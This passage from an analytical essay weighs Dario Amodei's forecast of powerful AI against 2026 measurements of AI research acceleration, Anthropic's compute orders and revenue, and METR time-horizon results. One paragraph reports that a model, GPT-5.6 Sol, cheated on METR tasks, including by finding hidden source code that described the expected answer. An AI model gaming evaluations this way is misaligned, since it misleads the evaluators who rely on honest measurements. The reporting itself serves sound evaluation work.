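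The objection can be tested properly when the speed-ups are larger. If AI makes one company 100% faster and another 40% faster, the first gains about seven months on the second each year, and the top companies should stop changing places. Anthropic expects to keep such an advantage. In November 2026 Willison quoted its claim that "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same compute, build on one another and are hard for others to copy. Three improvements of 20% each do combine into a 73% gain. But competitors can find their own improvements, and as long as they can also use Claude, they get some of Anthropic's advantage.

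### What companies and outsiders measured in 2026

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes between how much research and development (R&D) AI does and how much faster AI progress becomes as a result. Most of the numbers companies publish measure the amount of work. Anthropic released its figures in June and OpenAI released its own in September. In November METR, an outside group, tried to measure progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

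| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code | Eight times as many lines per engineer as in 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Engineering and research, by employees' own estimates | About four times the output |
| METR survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Technical work, by workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times the productivity |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | One engineering task | Training code made about 52 times faster |
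| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hours that AI agents run | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday |
| METR, October 2026 | Overall progress, on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier pace |

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain is the median answer from 130 research employees, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers easily overestimate how much AI helps them.

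The 52-fold result comes from a test that Anthropic gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI and must make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The improvement from 3-fold to 52-fold in a year is remarkable, but the model did not choose the goal, and a computer could check the result. Anthropic warned that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

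OpenAI's figure counts days an agent wastes the same as days it finds something. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures.

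METR's assessment is the closest to what Amodei estimated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

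If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI was adding about 80% to the earlier pace, compared with Amodei's estimate of 15–20% in February. The jump is large but fits the snowballing he described. His estimate had tripled or quadrupled in six months, from 5% to 15–20%. Eight more months at that rate would bring it to between 65% and 127% by October.

The agreement may be partly luck. METR estimated that progress was 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. AI's contribution would be about 32% at 1.4 but only 8% at 1.1, which is less than Amodei had claimed in February. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR does have some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly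 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Anthropic calls acceleration "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the doubling obvious and stressed that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

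### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can double while AI companies are also adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues asked when it would keep accelerating without any more of either. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their estimates, 1% more efficient algorithms raise a model's score by about 0.065 points, and 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. To close the loop, those 0.065 points must make research at least 1% more productive, which works out at

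1% / 0.065 ≈ 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. If Anthropic's employees became four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself, even on a generous estimate. The team thought it was getting stronger, but warned that its data were very rough.

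Amodei's dates don't require a self-sustaining loop, because compute is still growing. A bigger risk to them is that AI may speed up progress mainly on verifiable tasks, another possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise. METR's doubling also comes from well-specified tasks. Such a speedup would help least with the hard-to-verify tasks that Amodei was least sure of.

His claim that one generation of AI may build the next on its own is more demanding, because it leaves no steps for people. The hardest step to hand over is deciding what to try. Anthropic tested this by picking 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and showing models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's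 choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Claude did better when people had already chosen the question. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people also wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

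OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its researchers' agents do. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, about two months after Amodei's window closes.

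## Why he does not buy computing power to match his forecast

Anthropic has to order data centers a year or two before it can use them, so its orders are some evidence of what Amodei expects. Patel thought they were too small for Amodei's forecast. He said anyone who really expected a country of geniuses within one to three years would want "as big a data center as you can get", because an AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would be worth trillions of dollars. Yet Amodei had recently told another interviewer that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors, and Patel thought this caution would make sense for someone who expected slower progress.

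Amodei answered that "it actually all fits together." He described two fast curves, one for the models' abilities and a later one for their spread through the economy. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the country of geniuses, and he could "even stretch it to five years", though he doubted it would take that long. He could therefore be confident about the technology without knowing when he would have the money to pay for a data center.

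### A trillion-dollar order

Amodei used Anthropic's own growth to explain the danger. Its annualized revenue (roughly a recent month's sales times twelve) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion a year of compute well in advance, and a five-year contract would cost $5 trillion. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

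He gave two other ways to fail, which were growth of five times a year instead of ten and growth that arrives a year late. A simple model can compare all three. Let C be the yearly bill for compute, R the run rate when the bill starts, and g the factor by which revenue grows each year. If compute is the only cost, the total loss before revenue catches up is

loss = [C ln(C/R) − (C − R)] / ln g.

| What happens | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Time to catch up | Total loss |
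|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows about 9 times a year | $800 billion | 5 weeks | $11 billion |
| Revenue grows 5 times a year | $250 billion | 10 months | $395 billion |
| Revenue grows 10 times a year, but a year late | $100 billion | 12 months | $609 billion |

The $800 billion example is the weakest of the three. If the company were still growing ninefold a year, its revenue would catch up with its costs in about five weeks, and investors would probably lend it the $11 billion it would lose until then. It would go bankrupt only if growth stopped and it kept losing $200 billion a year. The other two examples support Amodei's point, since few companies could survive losses of $400 billion to $600 billion.

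His caution is also consistent with his forecast. Suppose trillion-dollar revenue requires a country of geniuses and comes a year after it. The geniuses would then have had to arrive by the end of 2026 for the revenue to pay for the order at the end of 2027. A 50% chance of arrival within two or three years implies only about an 18–26% chance of arrival by the end of 2026, assuming the yearly chance stays constant until they arrive. Placing the order would therefore have been reckless even if he believed his forecast.

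The same reasoning makes Patel's objection harder to answer later. Amodei's forecast gives even odds of a "country of geniuses" by early 2028 or 2029. Allowing another year or two for revenue to follow implies trillions of dollars in revenue between 2029 and 2031. Anthropic would have to order compute for 2029 in 2027 or 2028.

### The industry's gigawatts

Patel said that even the forecast's longest timeline seemed to call for $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei replied with an estimate that the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026, that this was roughly tripling every year, and that each gigawatt cost $10–15 billion a year. He concluded that the industry would spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029."

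He was doing the sum in his head, and it depends on whether the gigawatts are each year's total or each year's additions. He said "building", which suggests additions, but he multiplied them as if they were totals:

| Year | Gigawatts | Yearly cost if these are totals | Yearly cost if these are additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion | $400–825 billion |
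| 2028 | 100 | $1–1.5 trillion | $1.4–2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 | $3–4.5 trillion | $4.4–6.8 trillion |

The last column leaves out anything built before 2026. Either way, "multiple trillions" is right for 2029 and a bit early for 2028.

The starting point looks reasonable. Ma listed 2026 spending plans of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta, a total of up to $520 billion. If a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year for five years, that would buy roughly 7–10 gigawatts, before counting Microsoft and others. Some of the money will go to things other than AI, so this is only a rough check. The tripling is much less certain, because the industry would have to build 20 times as much in 2029 as in 2026.

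The table also shows that nobody could have filled the trillion-dollar order in Amodei's example, because it exceeds his estimate of what the whole industry would be using in 2027. He told Patel that a far larger order, for $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027, "can't be produced". So Patel's real question is whether Anthropic was buying as much as it could get. Amodei said it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" but an amount comparable to the biggest. When Patel supposed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, Amodei said the numbers were too small.

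### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Amodei's defense depends on diffusion taking time, and Patel doubted that it would. "Diffusion is cope," he said, meaning that people blame slow adoption when a model can't do the job. He argued that companies should find it easier to take on AI than to hire people, which they already manage to do, paying them more than $50 trillion a year worldwide. An AI can read a company's Slack messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy. An employer who hires a new person can't be sure how well that person will work, but can hire a thousand copies of a model that has already proved itself.

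Amodei answered from his experience of selling Claude Code. It is easy to install, but a large company that sells food adopts it many months after individual developers and startups do. The company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, explain that to the managers below them and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Medicine takes even longer, because someone has to discover the drug, test it, manufacture it and get it approved. Even the COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

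The comparison with hiring is less favorable to AI than Patel suggests. Companies already have contracts, managers and insurance for human employees, but they still have to work out who is responsible when an AI makes a costly mistake. They only have to do this once, and after that, adding another copy of the AI should be much easier than hiring another person. Adoption should therefore start slowly and then speed up.

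Patel's better argument was that geniuses don't need to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna won't use them, he said, "They'll start their own company." They could also work on AI research for the company that built them. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion, given that returns are logarithmic. Patel said that even diminishing returns on a genius "could be quite high". For training, $1 trillion buys about 3.3 times as much compute as $300 billion, which is roughly one more year of growth at the current rate. But returns on running a finished model needn't be logarithmic, because three times as much compute runs three times as many geniuses, and they can work on different problems.

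Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with Patel about diffusion, since most people use only a small part of what current models can do. But he also thought Amodei's forecast of AI's impact was far too modest given the abilities Amodei predicted. Amodei expects the economy to grow by 10–20% a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards. At 15%, the economy would double in five years, but even that looks small for a world with millions of tireless AI workers who are better than Nobel Prize winners. In Amodei's slow case, industry revenue is in the low hundreds of billions when those workers arrive, which is less than 1% of what the world pays people.

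Laboratories, regulators and factories can't work as fast as a model, so a delay of a year or two is easy to defend. A five-year delay is harder to defend, because Amodei's examples come from today's tools, which someone has to set up and instruct. He said of one such chore that the model can do it, "but I have to tell the model to do that." A country of geniuses could write the security review, rewrite the old software and train the staff without much instruction. The remaining delay would be the time people take to give permission, and a company whose competitors were already using the geniuses would have a strong reason to hurry.

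### What happened to revenue in 2026

In February Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow "somewhat this year", though he expected it to stay fast. Growth first became much faster. VentureBeat quoted him telling Anthropic's developer conference in May, "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year." He said the company had seen 80x instead.

The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is wrong, as the article itself makes clear. The 80-fold figure is an annualized rate. Anthropic's run rate had roughly tripled in three months, from $10 billion to $30 billion, and tripling every quarter for a year would multiply it by 3⁴ = 81.

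The company's filings for its stock market listing later showed the revenue it had actually earned. Sacra, a research firm, has collected the quarterly figures, and subtraction gives the one for late 2025:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter | Yearly growth at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | 4.7 times |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29 times |
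| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36 times |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6 times |

Growing tenfold in a year requires growing 78% a quarter. Anthropic grew much faster than that in the first half of 2026 and much slower in the summer, when growth returned to its late 2025 pace. So Amodei was right that growth would slow, but it did so only after a surge he hadn't planned for.

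The surge kept Anthropic's revenue ahead of his curve. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reported a run rate of $81 billion in November, whereas steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have brought it to about $68 billion by the end of October. The article also reported Anthropic's warning that growth may slow.

These figures also show how hard it would have been to judge the trillion-dollar order. If revenue keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did in the summer, the run rate will be a little under $500 billion at the end of 2027. By the same model as before, Anthropic would lose about $136 billion before catching up, slightly less than the $146.6 billion it had in cash, investments and credit in September. But Sacra's run-rate figures for the same few months of sales, $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October, imply that revenue is growing only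 2.3-fold a year. At that pace the loss would be about $900 billion, enough to ruin the company.

### Too little compute, then a lot more

Amodei had told Patel that he accepted "some risk that there's so much demand that you can't support the revenue". By spring, demand had exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, and Claude Code users were complaining about tight usage limits. In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center that Elon Musk's xAI had built in Memphis, which gave it 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts within a month. In April it had agreed to deals with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts and with Amazon for up to five more, but that capacity would take longer to build.

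Renting computing power at short notice was expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company explained that $5 billion of short-term compute cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

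This partly supports what Amodei told Patel about profit. He said an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand, because it has bought too little compute and customers use most of it. In his example, $100 billion of compute brings in $150 billion of revenue, or $1.50 for each dollar. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter and made an operating profit. But Amodei's example assumes that a company can't buy more compute once demand arrives. Anthropic could buy more, and paying for it turned the company's profit into a loss.

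Anthropic has since ordered much more computing power. In November 2025 it had announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centers. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that a year later its commitments came to about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that this total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments.

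These commitments are less than a fifth of the $5 trillion order in Amodei's example, and Anthropic will pay them over up to two decades. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, a little more than Anthropic's current run rate. That suits a company that expects hundreds of billions in revenue but isn't counting on trillions.

Customers have promised much less in return. Amodei told Patel that business customers are "less fickle" than consumers, but many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Tully calculated that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in contracts it had listed in October. So far the customers have stayed and spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers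 were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

The stock market listing gave Anthropic more room for error. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the company sold 980 million shares, more than it had planned and at a higher price than it had first suggested. The sale raised about $80 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock.

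### Selling what it doesn't need

Mowshowitz also objected that a company that buys too much compute can sell the surplus, so it goes bankrupt only if it has to sell at a loss. He granted that sellers and investors might never have let Anthropic place such a huge order.

In 2026 he would have been right about resale. Musk's company rented spare compute to Anthropic, a competitor. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, will reach $3.1 billion a month. Short-term compute cost much more than long-term compute, so a company that had ordered too much in 2025 could probably have sold the excess at a profit.

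Resale works when one company misjudges its own sales. If Anthropic's customers had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would have needed the chips. But Amodei was worried that the country of geniuses would arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. Every AI company would then have too much compute at the same time, and the price would fall just when Anthropic needed to sell. With growth of five times a year, Anthropic would also have had about $750 billion a year of compute to sell, more than the whole industry would be using in 2027 if Amodei's gigawatt figures are totals. Resale makes a moderately larger order safer, but it couldn't have made the order in his example safe.

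### Trillions of dollars before 2030

Patel told Amodei that his worldview seemed compatible with being ten years away from trillions of dollars in value. "That's just not my view," Amodei said. He found it hard to imagine that the industry wouldn't earn "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030", and even in his slow case revenue reaches that level by 2030.

"Trillions" means at least $2 trillion a year. For Anthropic to earn a third of that, its run rate would have to reach about $670 billion by the end of 2029, roughly doubling every year from $81 billion. This is slower than either of its recent growth rates. There should also be enough compute if Amodei's industry figures hold. At $1.50 to $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, the $1–1.5 trillion of compute he expects for 2028 would support $1.5–3 trillion in revenue.

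Investors seem to expect slightly less revenue than Amodei forecasts. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. If required revenue rises in proportion to valuation, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires about $540–700 billion. Three companies of that size would have combined revenue of $1.6–2.1 trillion, which only just reaches Amodei's forecast, a year later than he predicts.

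To earn $2 trillion, AI companies need to do work that employers now pay people for, because spending on business software is too small. An analyst whom Fried quotes puts that spending at almost $1.5 trillion a year worldwide, excluding China. Two trillion dollars is 4% of the $50 trillion in wages that Patel mentioned, but companies have barely started paying AI companies for such work. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter it received less than 0.1% of what those companies spent. Competition could also hold revenue down while usage rises. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

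Amodei didn't say what counts as AI revenue, which could determine whether he is right. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, and Amazon buys chips from Nvidia, all three companies record sales. The total would reach $2 trillion much sooner if it included all of these sales rather than only what customers pay. By the stricter count, the forecast is plausible but far from the near certainty Amodei expressed. Revenue would have to keep doubling every year for about three more years, and growth at the industry's fastest-growing company has just slowed.

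### What he gains from early dates

A company whose value depends on its revenue in 2030 is worth more today if investors believe that AI will transform the economy before then. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, about three months after the interview, and its listing in November made its seven founders billionaires. Amodei therefore had a lot to gain from forecasting an early date, whether or not he thought about it that way.

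A wrong forecast could also hurt him. He says he publishes his dates so that lawmakers will act in time, and if early 2029 comes without a country of geniuses, they will have a reason to ignore his next warning. But that would happen years after the money arrives. Being wrong in public hasn't hurt him financially so far. His prediction that AI would write 90% of code failed in September 2025 by most people's reading, and within fourteen months investors valued his company at $1.5 trillion.

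His remarks about revenue are better evidence of his honesty. Someone who only wanted to excite investors wouldn't have told them that growth would probably slow, that trillions in revenue might arrive five years after the technology, or that a small mistake could bankrupt the company. But caution appeals to investors too, and he came across as someone who could be trusted with their money as well as someone with the most exciting technology. In the same answer, he said that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool."

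The timing also weakens the charge of salesmanship. Amodei wrote down his scaling hypothesis in 2017, years before he had a company to sell, and by 2019 he gave it even odds. He most likely believes his forecast. But sincerity doesn't remove the bias, because people who expected powerful AI soon were the most likely to start companies like Anthropic, and investors gave the most money to those who were persuasive. A sincere chief executive of a leading AI company would probably predict early dates even if the evidence for them were weak.

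## The forecast against measured progress and other forecasters

The best-known outside measurements for checking Amodei's forecast come from METR, which estimates how long a software task AI can complete. In November 2025, Greenblatt used METR's trend to argue that Anthropic's official forecast of early 2027 was very unlikely to come true. AI advanced faster in 2026 than he expected, but mostly on work that a computer can check.

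### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

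P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, though the chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

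The people METR pays are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and are checked automatically. METR found that agents do much worse when someone judges the whole result, as an employer would.

### Where the trend pointed in late 2025

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt extended the trend to the end of 2026 and got a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%.

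Those two numbers give a β of about 0.83. A model on that curve would complete about a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week and fail one in eleven of those that take an hour. It would be a useful assistant, but far from able to run a research laboratory.

The trend was less discouraging for the dates Amodei gave Patel. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours and 5.8 above three hours. Starting from Greenblatt's figures for the end of 2026, AI would reach month-long software tasks on these dates:

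| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Four months | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |

Three of the four dates fall before February 2029, when Amodei's window ends. Greenblatt did a similar calculation earlier in 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and found that 80% success on month-long tasks was four years away. For software, METR's trend was therefore roughly compatible with Amodei's hunch, but the trend didn't cover novels, biology or most of the other work in his definition.

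### Why Greenblatt gave early 2027 only 6%

Powerful AI by early 2027 required progress far above the trend, and Greenblatt thought that would probably take a breakthrough in training methods. He guessed that breakthroughs big enough to change the trend in AI for software happen about once every ten years.

Greenblatt considered several ways the trend might mislead him. Horizons could grow faster and faster, because an agent that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can work on a task of almost any length. He accepted this in principle, but thought Anthropic would be right only if almost all of the effect arrived within the next two doublings. AI could also speed up its own development, though he expected a large effect only once it was much more capable.

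He had more sympathy for an argument from recent experience. AI could barely do software engineering without help in mid-2024 but was fairly good at it a year and a half later, so another year and a half might be enough for it to master the work. He admitted that METR's trend had a short record and that people may have noticed it partly because it looked so regular. He therefore gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

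Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not, even if AI automated engineering by then. METR compares AI with good engineers, but an AI that replaces a whole department has to beat the best engineers at their hardest problems. In other fields, AI has often needed more than a year to get from good to best. A whole job also requires many skills that few individual tasks do, and a model that lacks one of them can do many extremely impressive things and still need a person to work with it. Outside engineering, the model would have to acquire the skills and data of every other field, so he allowed up to four more years.

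This last argument is the hardest for Amodei to answer because it doesn't depend on METR's trend and applies equally to 2027 and 2029.

### The checkpoints for March 2027

Anthropic hadn't said what should happen on the way to early 2027, so Greenblatt worked it out. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a couple of years. In the scenario, something like powerful AI appears in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that the real world in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025, which left 27 months of the story to fit into the 17 months before March 2027. He therefore ran the scenario in about 60% of the time:

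| Date | Research engineers' speed | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | All research engineering |
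| February 2027 | Not applicable | All AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not applicable | Powerful AI |

He himself forecast progress three to four times slower. He expected December 2026 to match the March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks that take nearly a day.

Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set these checkpoints, and the company could have expected a different route. But unless progress jumps suddenly, any route to March 2027 has to pass through something similar.

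### Time horizons in 2026

METR's time horizon estimates rose so quickly that they soon became unreliable. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. On 14 January, a METR researcher published forecasts for the year, then wrote a month later in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that February, was about 12 hours. That would put the model about eight months ahead of Greenblatt's extrapolation. But Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The low end of that interval would have been almost exactly on the trend.

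In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. The year-end figure Greenblatt had taken from the trend was therefore also the longest time the test could reliably measure, and models had reached it with more than half the year left.

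In June, cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

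*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. It found that the horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours could mean 5 or 28, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress, which is a serious error when scoring a checkpoint but a small one when forecasting 2029.

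Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easy for this reason, but the growth of 2025 and 2026 was not, because OpenAI's o3 had already reached a horizon of 110 minutes by the spring of 2025.

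In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker when a task called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its staff's job, the staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Amodei's forecast is most vulnerable on tasks like these, and in late 2026 the best public evidence about them was still poor.

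### Scoring the checkpoints

Nobody has a good measurement of how much faster engineers work with AI. Greenblatt's standard is strict, since a speed of 1.8 means AI helps the company as much as if its engineers thought, typed and talked 1.8 times as fast. In March 2026 Anthropic's research staff guessed that AI had multiplied their output by four, while technical workers in a METR survey guessed 1.4 to 2 times. The March checkpoint of 1.8 times is within the survey's range and well below the staff's guess, so Anthropic may well have met it.

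METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, gives some evidence about June. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6, from February, or Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's checkpoints rise from 1.8 in March to almost 3 in June, a factor of about 1.6. On this one task, which has an easily measured result, the newer model therefore improved enough to keep up with the schedule. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show whether the engineers had reached the level the schedule required.

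The schedule was clearly too fast by September, when AI should have been completing nine in ten tasks that take an engineer a few weeks. OpenAI's figures for August show that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that take only four to eight hours. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, the checkpoint for February 2027. December's checkpoint is easier, but it also looks out of reach because people at Anthropic still direct and review the engineering.

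Greenblatt's own forecast erred in the other direction:

| Measure | Needed for March 2027 | Greenblatt's forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical engineering tasks at AI companies | All of them by December | Nearly a day long by December | People still stepped in on many tasks of four to eight hours in August |
| Huge software projects that are easy to check | Usually done by October or November | No separate figure | Often done by the spring |
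| Overall pace of AI progress | Much faster by December | 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace in 2026 | About twice the old pace at Anthropic |
| Yearly revenue of AI companies | No figure | About $100 billion by May 2027 | Anthropic alone was at $81 billion in November |

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt forecast 1.15 to 1.3 and that METR estimated about 1.3 to 3, so the top of Greenblatt's range is roughly the bottom of METR's. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people hadn't seen the acceleration coming.

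The third row also conflicts with Greenblatt's calculation that engineers working ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI caused most of the increase, then by his calculation its engineers should be working more than ten times as fast, which hardly anyone believes. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI helps with research in ways his calculation left out. If it left something out, his argument against early dates is weaker, because he based it on that calculation.

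### How Greenblatt changed his mind

Greenblatt shortened his timelines in the spring of 2026 and explained why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected that on software engineering (SWE) tasks that were easy and cheap to check and didn't require new ideas, AI could handle tasks about four times longer than METR's tests suggested. The factor looked closer to 20, and possibly well over 100. He thought that by 1 March public models had an even chance of completing such tasks when they would take a person between a month and several years. Claude had already written a C compiler almost entirely on its own.

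These models do well because they can keep checking their work. A model writes tests, runs its program, fixes what fails and repeats, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt gave models two software projects that he estimated would take people 3 to 30 years, and they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on them. On a hard AI research problem, where they had to find good ideas and choose among them, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. He also thought their judgment was improving much more slowly than their other skills.

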